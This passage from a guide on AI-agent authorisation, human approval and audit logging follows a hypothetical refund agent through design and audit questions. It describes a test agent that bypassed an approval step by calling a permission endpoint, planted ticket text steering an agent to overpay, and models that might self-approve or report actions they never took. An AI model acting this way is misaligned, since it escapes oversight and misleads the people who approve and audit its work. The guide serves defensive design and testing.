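| The requester | Someone whom Dana trusts less than Sam gets a refund on the strength of her decision about him |
| The action | The agent refunds a different order, or sends the money to a different card |
| The exact amount | Dana agrees to 90 dollars and the agent pays 900 |
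| The expiry | The customer keeps the item, and weeks later the agent pays anyway |
| Single use | The agent repeats the request after a network error and pays twice |

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend showing the reviewer the actual tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of these change afterwards. GitHub already has a comparable rule for code review. According to its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval of a pull request if a developer then adds new commits, as it does with a human reviewer's approval.

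### Emily's request for a dashboard

In November 2026, the product manager Vivek Vuppala worked through a complete example in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, based on a test of an office assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and called the permission endpoint, which software uses to change who has access. No instruction or attack had prompted this.

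Vuppala then describes how the process should work for a hypothetical employee, Emily, who needs to view the usage dashboard of a customer called Acme:

1. Emily asks the assistant for access. The system takes her identity from her login and looks up her account in the analytics application.
2. The agent searches a catalogue that lists only dashboards she may know about. If two match, it asks her to choose.
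3. A policy check confirms that she works on the Acme account and may request viewing access.
4. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit, and she confirms. The system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. This permission expires if the agent doesn't use it.
5. The request system compares the submission with the record, verifies the caller and accepts the request once. It returns a tracking number. If the reply gets lost and the agent sends the identical request again, it gets the same number and creates no second request. A different dashboard would need a new confirmation.
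6. While the request is pending, Emily writes that the owner is out and asks the agent to just give her access. The agent tries the permission endpoint. The application recognises the caller as the assistant and refuses.
7. The agent tells Emily that the request still needs approval. If company policy names a backup approver, it offers to ask that person.
8. The approver agrees. A separate provisioning service, whose credential the agent never sees, reads the account, dashboard and access level from the stored record and ignores anything the agent says about them. It checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has left the Acme account in the meantime, the process pauses for review.
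9. The provisioning service asks the application to grant access, and the application checks that the service may do so.
10. The agent checks whether Emily's account can now open the dashboard, because a missing licence could still block it. If she can, it sends her the link.

Emily's confirmation in step 4 lets the agent file one request. Only the approver's decision in step 8 entitles her to see anything. Sam's refund could follow the same pattern, with Sam confirming that the agent has the right order and amount, and Dana deciding whether to pay.

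Vuppala suggests testing the design with three runs. The first follows the normal path. In the second, the agent tries to grant access directly, and Emily's permissions must not change. The third simulates a timeout after the system has saved the request, and a retry must not create a duplicate.

The account of the test agent is one anecdote, and Vuppala doesn't say whether the agent's call succeeded. But it shows that an approval step needs enforcement even when everyone has good intentions, because an agent trying to help may bypass it.

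### Keeping the approval out of the agent's reach

Step 6 works because the agent has no credential that could change permissions. Approvals need the same protection. If the refund tool had an `approved` field that the model filled in, the model could write "true" because Dana agreed, because Sam claims in the ticket that she did, or because the customer sounds upset. The payment system would receive the same value each time. An agent that operates Dana's browser while she is logged in could also press the approval button for her.

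The company should therefore have separate software ask Dana and store her answer. For routine requests, Vuppala thinks a logged-in session may be enough. For riskier ones, he wants proof that the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a biometric check that detects whether a living person is present. A passkey is a secret key on Dana's phone or computer that works only after she unlocks the device, for instance with a fingerprint.

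A passkey proves that Dana approved something, but not that she saw the right amount, because an agent that writes its own approval request could describe a 900-dollar refund as a 90-dollar one. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by taking the details from a trusted record of the agent's actual calls.

Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators count Copilot's approval of a pull request as one of the required approvals. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. GitHub didn't say in its announcement whether Copilot can approve changes that Copilot wrote. An administrator should find out before turning the option on, because Copilot might otherwise both write and approve a developer's change.

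### OpenAI's default for write actions

In OpenAI's workspace agents, actions that change something in a connected app require human approval by default. Builders can change the setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask", or choose a custom rule for particular actions, if the app supports it.

OpenAI doesn't specify who is asked for approval. Presumably it is whoever is running the agent. If that is Sam, the default catches mistakes, but his approval doesn't mean Dana has authorized the action. Dana could then publish an agent that uses her account, leave "Always ask" on, and believe the setting protects her. She can find out who has to approve by testing the agent with a colleague's login.

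Administrators can set a stronger control that doesn't depend on who approves, by limiting the values that an app's actions accept across the whole workspace. A ceiling on refunds, for example, would apply to every agent that used the payment app. OpenAI also advises administrators to decide how people will review, approve and reverse changes before rolling out agents that can write to outside systems.

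### Approving without reading

Even the right approver adds little protection if she clicks "Approve" without reading the request. Much of the evidence comes from programmers, whose agents can ask permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

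Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. These results call for caution because the testers may have been less careful in a test environment, where a bad command could not hurt them, and because Anthropic used the results to argue for its own automated checks. But the decline during a session is hard to explain by the test setting alone.

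Smaller studies support this. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. The sample contains only cases of damage, so it can't show how often approvals work.

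More informative prompts help, but they take longer to read. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
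| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 7.9 points, with a range from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, reviewers let through about a quarter of the forbidden requests, and half of the requests they saw were forbidden. Dana would see forbidden requests much more rarely and might be less alert.

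For Sam's planted ticket, a prompt of the last kind could show Dana that the agent is about to pay 900 dollars and that the only evidence of finance's approval is a sentence Sam wrote. If the prompt showed only the order and the amount, the payment would look like any other refund.

The company can also ask for approval less often. Dana doesn't need to approve refunds within the requester's own limit, or those that a tool like `refund_damaged` has already checked against the order record. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans presented for their approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they want changes rather than because they see a danger, but the gap at least suggests that they read the plans.

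#### Rules written in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people set rules beforehand. Yan (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

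People who decided on every action blocked about 60 percent of unrequested actions. People who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked about 40 percent. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". In the rule-writing group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and people had approved 133 of them when the agent asked.

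Some of those approvals may have been deliberate, since a lounge pass can seem like a good idea. Yan also recruited extra people for the group that wrote rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The result still shows a problem with automating tasks, because a rule that tells the agent to ask only postpones the decision, and nobody is there to answer when the task runs at two in the morning.

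### Runs that nobody attends

Nightly runs also break when an administrator bans makers' stored credentials in Copilot Studio. Microsoft states that with the ban on, "All agent triggers must involve an active user."

Copilot Studio can start an agent automatically, for example when a file appears or on a schedule. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* (May 2026 version), these triggers could use only the maker's credentials, and an agent could work unattended only if every action that needed a login also used those credentials. Dana therefore had to choose between a nightly run on her own login, which brought back the original problem, and no nightly run.

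Microsoft has since announced triggers that run on the end user's credentials. According to a notice republished by itelio, the preview starts on 30 July 2026, and makers will be able to share such agents with users, for whom they will work in the background. Microsoft's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026), a roadmap entry dated ten days earlier, still listed the sharing feature as in development. If the triggers work as announced, a nightly run for Sam could pay refunds of up to 100 dollars, and larger refunds would still need somebody else's authority.

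Some runs don't need that authority at night. Dana's agent could read the tickets at two o'clock with a read-only account and leave her a list of refunds to approve at nine. The payment software should check each order again before it pays, because someone may have refunded it in the meantime. This works for ten refunds a night, but with two hundred, Dana would probably start approving them without reading them.

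#### A service account with narrow rights

If the company wants to pay refunds overnight, it can give the agent a service account that can run only `refund_damaged`. The order record sets the amount, so a planted sentence can't raise it. The account also keeps working when Dana goes on holiday or changes her password.

Copilot Studio's ban also covers service-account keys, so a company can keep the ban for agents that staff talk to and put its nightly agents in a separate environment without it. The company should then restrict who can build agents in that environment, because a builder there could also use a personal login.

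An account with narrow permissions limits what the agent can do, but it doesn't show who decided that the agent should do it every night, or whether that decision still stands. Accounts like this can remain active after the project they were made for ends, because they don't expire.

#### A standing grant

A standing grant records that decision. It could look like this:

```
agent        refund-agent
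granted by   head of finance
owner        Dana (deputy: Priya)
trigger      every day at 02:00
scope        refund_damaged, at most 1,000 dollars per order
cap          5,000 dollars per night
valid        1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027
```

The owner is the person who answers for the grant and has to review it. Before each payment `a` at time `t`, software outside the model checks the following:

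```
a ∈ scope
start ≤ t < expiry
paid_tonight + amount(a) ≤ cap
the owner still holds the job that the grant depends on
```

If the agent has already refunded 4,500 dollars and the next refund is 900, the third line fails and the order waits for a person. The cap matters because nobody is watching. Without it, if a faulty warehouse scanner marked every parcel as damaged, the agent could refund them all before morning.

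The grant and the narrow account work best together. The account limits what the agent can do even if the software that reads the grant has a bug, and the grant gives the account an end date.

Michael Scott, security chief of the data-security company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that an agent's permissions should disappear when its work is finished. A nightly job has no final run, so its access needs a date by which somebody must renew it. *Control 2.26*, part of a set of security controls for financial firms, sets a maximum access period for all but the lowest-risk agents and requires a person to approve each renewal and record the business reason.

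If Dana forgets to renew the grant before it expires, customers will stop getting refunds on 1 March. A reminder two weeks earlier and a deputy who is allowed to renew it would usually prevent this.

### When the person responsible changes role or leaves

Suppose the nightly agent still runs on Dana's login when she leaves the company. If IT closes her account, the refunds stop, and her colleagues may learn of it from angry customers. If IT overlooks a stored credential, the agent keeps issuing refunds on the authority of someone who no longer works there.

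A move to another department can be harder to notice, because her account stays open. If she moves to marketing and nobody lowers her limit in the payment system, the agent keeps its 5,000-dollar limit. Scott describes this as a familiar problem with employees, who often keep access from earlier roles long after they need it.

Moving the job to a service account prevents the sudden stop, but somebody still has to take over responsibility for it. Microsoft's identity system, Entra, has a process for this. Every agent identity must have a sponsor, a person or group who decides whether to renew, extend or remove the agent. The sponsor's role is separate from that of the owner, the technical administrator who manages things like credentials. When a sponsor leaves the company, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager.

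The transfer ensures that the record names a current employee, but the manager may not know about it. Microsoft notes that without additional workflows nobody gets an alert, while the agent keeps all its permissions. Administrators can set up tasks that email the manager and any cosponsors when a sponsor moves or leaves. Making a group the sponsor also avoids a gap in sponsorship, though each member may assume that someone else is reviewing the agent.

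An email isn't a decision either. For an agent that pays out money, the company should suspend the grant when Dana's job changes and resume it only after her successor has read and accepted it. Until then, the agent can still prepare the list of refunds for someone to approve. If an agent only sends a morning summary, its grant could stay active for a few more weeks. Dana's unused approvals should also lapse when she leaves, which is the purpose of the check on the approver in step 8 of Emily's request.

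All this is easier if the company prepares before Dana's last day. In OpenAI's workspace agents, colleagues with editing rights can't transfer ownership of an agent or remove its owner. While the agent is active in a Slack channel, only the owner can add or update its apps. If Dana connected the payment system with her own login, only she can replace that login with a service account, and she has to do it before she leaves. Administrators can unpublish or delete the agent, which stops the payments, but the support team then has to build a new one.

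## Recording and auditing who caused an action

Before someone takes over Dana's agent, the company may want to find out which refunds it has paid and for whom. The payment system has this entry for Sam's refund:

```
time      2026-12-01 14:12:07
account   dana@example.com
action    refund order 4417
amount    900.00 USD
result    paid
```

Everything in the entry is accurate, but because it mentions neither Sam nor the agent, an auditor would conclude that Dana made the refund herself. Dana can't use the entry to show that she had nothing to do with the payment. Equally, if she had paid a friend 900 dollars by hand, she could blame the agent.

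### An entry that explains the refund

To reconstruct what happened, the auditor needs a record like this one:

```
run            run-58213, call 1
trigger        chat message 20417, received 14:11:52
requester      sam@example.com
identified by  company login to the chat tool
agent          refund-agent, version 7
access owner   dana@example.com
credential     Dana's stored login, token number 3061
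action         refund order 4417 to the card that paid for it
amount         900.00 USD
rule           account limit of 5,000.00; requester's limit not checked
approval       none
result         paid at 14:12:07, payment 99120
```

- `run` connects everything that happened between Sam's message and the payment. One run can pay several refunds, so each call has its own number too.
- `trigger` is the event that started the run. For a nightly job, it would be the schedule's identifier.
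- `requester` is Sam, and `identified by` shows how good the evidence for that is, which depends on the trigger.
- `agent` includes the version because people change instructions. If a colleague had rewritten the refund rule that morning, the auditor could see which rule was in force.
- `access owner` and `credential` are separate because Dana's access can be used in more than one way. The token number distinguishes the agent's payments from those she enters herself. The log must not contain the token, or anyone who can read the log could use it.
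- `action` and `amount` are the values that the payment system received, which may differ from what the agent told Sam.
- `rule` is the check that the software applied. Here it explains why the payment went through.
- `approval` would name the person who agreed and the exact values they agreed to.
- `result` should also cover refusals. If the payment system refuses Sam 900 dollars and he then gets nine refunds of 100 dollars, the refused attempt helps explain the other nine.

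This record is still incomplete when the agent acts on planted text. If Dana starts a run and it makes a payment because of a sentence in Sam's ticket, `requester` will contain Dana's name. The record must therefore also list what the run had read, with the author of each item. The list narrows the search but doesn't prove the cause, since a run that reads sixty tickets before making a payment will list sixty authors.

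### The login user ID in Linux

Linux has long had to record who is responsible when people act through another account. Administrators log in as themselves and then become root with a command such as `sudo`. If the system recorded only the current account, every administrator's changes would appear under root.

Linux therefore keeps a second number, the login user ID, which appears in its audit log as `auid`. According to Red Hat's *Audit System Reference*, the system assigns this number at login and every process inherits it, even after the user switches accounts. *Tracking Linux UIDs across process creation* (2016) demonstrates this with a user called matty, whose account has the number 1000:

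| Step | Current user ID | Login user ID |
|---|---|---|
| matty logs in | 1000 | 1000 |
| He becomes root with `sudo -i` | 0 | 1000 |
| He starts another shell as root | 0 | 1000 |

This depends on setting the number in the right place. Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid* (2023), the manual for the module that sets it, limits the module to places where people or jobs enter the system, such as a login screen, a remote login or the scheduler. Using it for `sudo` would replace the original number with that of the new account, which "defeats the purpose". For Dana's agent, the entry point is the chat tool, which verified Sam's login. The refund tool switches to Dana's access, so it must not replace Sam's name with hers as the requester.

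Steve Grubb, who wrote the module, explained on a Red Hat mailing list that each login also gets a session number, which lets an auditor trace any action back to a particular login. The run identifier similarly lets an auditor trace an agent's action back to a particular run.

The mechanism fails for background services, though. Grubb notes that a service started by systemd, the program that starts most Linux services, belongs to no user's session, so its login user ID is always −1, meaning "unset". Red Hat's support article *Very high number of auid=unset entries in audit.log?* describes the resulting worry that the log doesn't identify who made a change. On older systems, a service that an administrator started by hand inherited her login ID, so everything it later did for other people was logged under her ID. Dana's refund log has the same defect.

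An agent usually runs as a background service too. It receives Sam's message over a network instead of running inside his session, so it can't inherit his identity from the operating system. Each program has to pass his identity on explicitly, for example in a token that names Sam as the subject and the agent in the `act` claim.

### What the products record

#### OpenAI's workspace agents

OpenAI offers compliance logs to its Enterprise and Edu customers. According to OpenAI, the events for workspace agents include:

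- changes to an agent, and the creation, change or deletion of its triggers
- the start, completion or failure of each run
- requests to connected apps, their completion, and the OAuth login involved
- messages the agent wrote and skills it used
- anything it read from, wrote to or deleted from its memory

OpenAI collects the events in windows of about ten minutes and says that 99 percent of them reach the log within 30 minutes. It may deliver the same event more than once, so the company receiving them has to remove duplicates by event number, or one refund of 900 dollars could look like two.

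Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, lists the fields of these records in its import documentation. They cover most of what Sam's entry needs. The log can show who initiated a run, whether the agent was shared, which schedule or webhook started the run and, for runs in ChatGPT, the text of the message. It also includes identifiers for the run and the agent's version. An agent's recorded configuration includes each connector's login type and approval policy. In Elastic's example, a sales agent connected to Salesforce has this policy set to "never".

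However, the log includes the initiator's login identifier only "when available". That could be a problem in Slack, where someone may use an agent without signing in to ChatGPT. If the log then contains only a display name, it is poor evidence of who triggered the action, because people can often change their display names.

Elastic's list also has no obvious field for the amount of a refund. The auditor could probably find it elsewhere, since Elastic describes a separate log of requests to connected apps that includes their input, and OpenAI says its Compliance API provides traces of every run.

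Dana can't look this up herself. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, a workspace owner or administrator must create a key for reading the logs, and only an owner can grant broad access. As the agent's builder, Dana gets statistics such as the number of runs and users, but she couldn't tell from them who asked for a particular refund.

#### Claude Tag

When Anthropic introduced Claude Tag's access model in June, it stated that it records every routine, memory write and network call made with the agent's credentials. But in July, *Review what Claude Tag has done* described an hourly export that left out Git and MCP traffic and was available only on request. By December, Anthropic described the export of network events as "best effort" and warned that a request can go through without appearing there. Administrators therefore can't use a missing entry as proof that Claude did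 nothing.

For Sam's refund, it matters more that Claude Tag has "no per-action log of every task and who asked". The available records identify him only indirectly:

- The payment system records the service account that Claude used.
- The Slack thread contains his request, unless he has deleted it.
- If a routine made the payment, the Activity page shows who created the routine, but not who wrote the tickets it read.
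- On the Enterprise plan, a company with the Compliance API enabled can read the session's transcript, which contains the prompts, Claude's tool calls and their results.

Code changes are easier to trace, because each pull request links back to the Slack thread it came from. In December only owners of the company's Claude organisation could open the Activity page, but anyone in a channel can read its threads and ask Claude to list its scheduled work.

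#### Microsoft's agents

Microsoft collects audit entries for its agents in Purview, its compliance portal. According to Microsoft, an entry for a conversation includes the user, the time, and the agent's name, identifier and version. It also lists the files, emails and other resources that the agent accessed, whether each access succeeded, and whether the system detected a prompt injection in any of them. An auditor could use this list to connect one of Dana's runs to one of Sam's documents, but the prompt injection flag helps only if Microsoft's detector recognised the text as an attack.

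Microsoft also logs changes to Copilot Studio agents, with separate events for sharing an agent, publishing it and changing its authentication settings. An auditor could therefore find out when Dana shared the agent with support. The entry for a conversation includes an identifier for the transcript but not the text, which another Microsoft tool tries to retrieve.

Audit logs can have gaps. Microsoft says that Copilot Studio doesn't log some channels and records events only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence. In *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, Asböck (2026) blocked several agents as an administrator and then searched the log. It contained some of his blocks and the change that disabled third-party agents, but no entries for the Microsoft prebuilt agents or SharePoint agents he had also blocked.

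According to Microsoft, Entra's logs can show who initiated an operation and who performed it, and a property called `agentType` marks the agents. Another Microsoft document warns that operations started by an agent's identity otherwise look like those of ordinary software, and operations started by an agent's user account look like a person's. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* adds that companies' existing alerts don't recognise the new values until someone updates them.

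#### GitHub's Copilot

GitHub has the clearest record of the requester. Its *Audit log events for agents* describes an entry with the action, the person who initiated it, a field marking the actor as an agent, and the agent's session number. GitHub can do this more easily than most companies because it runs both the agent and the service where the agent acts. In Dana's company, by contrast, the payment system has no record of the chat where Sam wrote his request.

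| Product | Does the log identify who asked? | Where an action's details appear | Who can read the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's workspace agents | Yes, but the login identifier only when available | Probably in run traces or the log for connected apps | People with a key that a workspace owner or administrator created |
| Claude Tag in channels | Not for each action | Session transcripts, on the Enterprise plan | Owners for the Activity page, channel members for threads |
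| Copilot Studio | Yes, where it logs the channel | The entry lists resources, and the conversation text is separate | Tenant administrators, and compliance managers for the text |
| GitHub's Copilot | Yes | The entry shows the action, such as creating a pull request | Enterprise owners |

### Joining the logs of different systems

If the agent uses Sam's token to make the payment, the payment system's own log will contain his name. If the agent uses Dana's login or a service account, someone has to match the payment with the agent's log to identify Sam.

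Graeber demonstrates such a match in Microsoft's systems. In Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an agent sends an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to someone outside the company. He staged the event with his own test account and then traced it:

1. The mail system's log showed the agent's identifier, the user's account, the recipient and the subject. It also showed an internet address, but this belonged to Microsoft.
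2. The entry contained a token number and a request number. Graeber looked for the same numbers in the log of Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Microsoft's services. The matching entry had the address that the request really came from.
3. He then searched the sign-in log for the token number and found the agent's name, the user and the rights that the token carried.

No field recorded that the agent was acting on the user's behalf. Graeber inferred this from two values, one marking the program as an agent and one marking the user as a person. He recommends that investigators reproduce each kind of login to learn what it looks like in the logs.

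The method works because the services share identifiers. Microsoft lists five logs that carry them: those for Entra sign-ins, Exchange, Graph, SharePoint and Teams. A payment system from another company won't have these numbers, so the refund tool should send its own. Many payment systems accept a free reference with each transaction, and the tool could put the run and call numbers there:

```
payment.reference = "run-58213/1"
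```

If the records share a number for each call, an auditor can look it up directly. Without a shared number, they have to compare the time, the order and the amount, which sometimes fit more than one request. For example, Sam and a colleague might both ask for 900 dollars on order 4417 within the same minute, and the agent might pay only once.

The tool should set the reference itself. If the model filled it in, a sentence planted in its input could make it write the number of someone else's run.

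### Reviewing what people can do through an agent

Logs show what an agent has already done. An access review looks for things people could do through it, whether or not anyone has tried:

1. List the company's agents and, for each tool, the credential it uses.
2. Write down what each credential permits, after any limits on the tool.
3. List everybody who can trigger the agent. This includes people who can write an email, ticket or document that it reads, and people who can edit its instructions.
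4. Look up what each of them may do alone in the connected system.
5. Flag everything that a person can do only through the agent, unless someone with the authority to decide has allowed it.
6. Remove the excess access, or get the decision made and record it.

The comparison in step 5 is:

```
excess(p) = P(agent) − P(p) − I(p)
```

- `P` again stands for what the agent or the person p may do alone.
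- `I(p)` is what the company has decided that p may cause through the agent.
- The minus sign removes everything in the next set from the one before it.

Suppose the company has three agents. The refund agent uses Dana's login and reads customers' emails, so Omar, a customer, can trigger it. The damaged-goods agent can only run `refund_damaged`, which finance has approved for support staff. The parcel agent looks up shipping dates in the stock database. Neither Sam nor Dana has an account there, but the company has decided that every employee may know these dates.

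| Agent and its access | Sam | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent: refunds up to 5,000 dollars | **Excess:** anything above 100 dollars | No excess | **Excess:** any refund |
| Damaged-goods agent: refunds up to 1,000 dollars for damaged orders | More than he can do alone, but allowed | No excess | Can't trigger it |
| Parcel agent: shipping dates | More than he can do alone, but allowed | More than she can do alone, but allowed | Can't trigger it |

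In five cells, someone can do more through the agent than alone. Recorded decisions cover three of them, so the company has to deal with the other two. If it had compared permissions without looking at decisions, it would have raised two false alarms about the parcel agent.

Step 3 is the hardest, because systems don't usually keep a list of the people whose text an agent reads. A reviewer who looked only at the sharing settings would miss Omar. The matrix also goes out of date when somebody joins a channel or gets a new limit. A change in a channel's membership or a Copilot Studio log entry for a sharing or authentication change could prompt a new review. Anthropic similarly advises administrators to start with a few channels, read the audit trail and then extend Claude's access one grant at a time.

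#### An automated check for builders' logins

Maester, a set of automated tests for the security settings of Microsoft's business software, can do part of this work. Its test *MT.1118* looks for Copilot Studio agents with tools that use author authentication, the setting that lets everybody use the builder's login. The test recommends changing each connector to user authentication and gives the finding a severity of medium.

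The test would find Dana's refund agent. It would also flag an agent she shared only with finance managers who have the same limit as she does, although nobody gains any access from it. It would miss a service account with a 5,000-dollar limit, because it checks for the builder's login, not for overly broad access.

Maester's claim that the agent has its builder's "full permissions" is too strong. Dana's agent can do only what its refund tool offers, but within that tool it can use her whole limit. The fixed severity is also a rough guide, since the same setting might let Sam pay 5,000 dollars through one agent and read the lunch menu through another. A company could run the test regularly and use the matrix to decide which findings are urgent.

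### Testing with two accounts

Settings and documentation may not match what an agent actually does, so the company can also test it. It creates a low account with Sam's permissions and a high account with Dana's, and makes the same request with each:

1. Try the action directly in the connected system with both accounts.
2. Ask the agent for the same action with both accounts, in the same words.
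3. Read the connected system's log to see what happened. The agent's reply isn't enough, since a model might report a refund that it never made.
4. Flag every action that the low account can do only through the agent.

The company should use a test copy of the payment system, or small orders that it can reverse. For Dana's original agent, the results would be:

| Request | Low account, directly | High account, directly | Low account, through the agent | High account, through the agent | Finding |
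|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 80 dollars | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid | None |
| Refund 900 dollars | Refused | Paid | **Paid** | Paid | Escalation |
| Refund 6,000 dollars | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | None |

The high account is a control. If the agent refused the 900 dollars to both accounts, the tool might be broken, and the refusal to the low account would prove nothing.

The tester should repeat this everywhere people can use the agent, because a workspace agent might use the requester's account in ChatGPT and a shared account in Slack. To test planted text, the tester can have the low account write a ticket that asks for 900 dollars and the high account start the run. If the agent pays, the tester can also check whether the log can be used to trace the payment to the low account.

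A few refusals aren't enough if only the model stands between Sam and the refund. Suppose the model wrongly pays in 5 percent of attempts. The chance of seeing this at least once in `n` independent attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ
```

With 20 attempts, that is about 64 percent, so more than a third of testers would see only refusals. Reaching 95 percent takes 59 attempts. A tester can avoid this problem by replacing the model with a script that always sends the 900-dollar call, as Mellafe Zuvic did in his audit of agent software. If the payment goes through with the low account, no software outside the model is enforcing Sam's limit.

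### A survey of agents' access

The password-manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in late May and early June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports these results:

| Finding | Who was counted |
|---|---|
| 71 percent said their agents can reach sensitive information | All respondents |
| At about four in ten, agents reach data outside their approval | Organisations |
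| 40 percent give agents persistent access to systems and secrets | Developers |
| 33 percent reported a breach or security incident linked to software accounts with too much access | Developers who use agents |

These figures suggest that an access review would find problems at many companies, but they are self-reported, and nobody checked the companies' systems. The incidents involve software accounts in general, so the figures don't show how many came from agents, or how many involved someone using an agent to exceed their own rights. 1Password benefits from these findings because it is building a product that records which agent received a credential and who authorised it.

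On logging, the article cites one senior network administrator at a mid-sized company and gives no percentages. The administrator described an outage that took a long time to trace because the audit trails for accounts that don't belong to people were "basically nonexistent".

Respondents also disagreed about who should answer for harm an agent causes, and 5 percent chose the agent itself. Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, would hold the person who authorised the agent's access responsible, "regardless of who was typing the prompts". This makes sense for the decision to share Dana's limit. But if Sam invented the damage to get a refund for a friend, blaming only Dana would excuse Sam. The company needs a log with both names to tell these cases apart.

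### Missing and false entries

Some records expire before anyone reviews them. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days, so a company that reviews refunds every quarter has to download them continuously. GitHub lets enterprise owners filter agents' activity over the last 180 days. Copilot Studio doesn't log some channels at all.

Microsoft's *Audit*, the documentation for an agent project called Entrabot, describes a design in which software refuses to perform a sensitive action unless it can write the log entry first. Each piece of code that performs such an action has to call the logging module beforehand, so if a developer forgets the call, the action can run unlogged. The log is meant to prove that the agent, not the human, acted. It has a field for the agent but none specifically for the requester, so a developer would have to record the requester in the general `metadata` field.

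A log entry written before an action can't show the outcome, so the software needs to write another one afterwards. OpenAI logs both the request to an app and its completion. One of Microsoft's agents for handling technical incidents records the start and end of every tool call, with the input, the output and a number shared by both entries. If the log shows that a refund started but not that it ended, the auditor should check the payment system before anyone tries again.

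A false entry can be worse than a missing one. If the model writes the `requester` field, Sam can claim to be Dana in his message, and the model may record her as the requester. The chat tool should supply the name from the login, and the model should have no way to change it. OpenAI makes its log files immutable, which stops people from editing an entry later but doesn't ensure that the entry was accurate to begin with. A second log in the payment system helps, because an attacker would have to falsify both consistently.

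Even a correct entry identifies an account and not necessarily a person. If someone has stolen Sam's password, every field will point to him.

### Privacy

Detailed logs create a privacy problem. Sam's request might mention that a customer is ill, and the log would keep a copy. If Dana asks an agent about salaries, a transcript with tool results contains the salaries, so anyone who can read transcripts can see them. Access to the log therefore needs to be restricted as carefully as access to the data.

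Employees may also misjudge what their employer can read. ChatGPT lets people lock a chat with a PIN, but OpenAI says that in Enterprise and Edu workspaces the messages still appear in the compliance logs. A company should tell its staff this before they rely on the lock.

The company can reduce the exposure by storing conversation text separately from the record of actions. Microsoft keeps Copilot Studio's transcripts apart from the audit entries and lets administrators set the text's retention period to zero days. With no retention, the company would still know that Sam used the agent, but it might not be able to show what he asked for. For refunds, it could keep the order, the amount and the identities for years and delete the conversation after a few weeks, once customers have had time to complain.

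Systems should also record who reads the logs. OpenAI logs every authenticated request to its Compliance API, so a company can check who has been reading its logs.

### Finding out after the payment

An alert based on a log comes after the action. If Sam's refund goes out at 14:12, the entry may not reach OpenAI's compliance log until 14:42, and a few entries take longer. The company could run this rule on every entry:

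```
alert if   amount > limit(requester)
           and no approval or recorded decision covers the payment
```

The rule and a check before the payment both need Sam's verified identity, his limit and any decision that lets him exceed it. If the company has this information and can change the refund tool, it should refuse the payment instead of reporting it half an hour later.

The alert is still useful when the company can't add a check, for example because the agent came from a supplier. It also catches payments that get past an existing check because of a bug. At 14:42 someone in finance could ask Sam about order 4417, try to recover the money and suspend the agent before it pays the next request.
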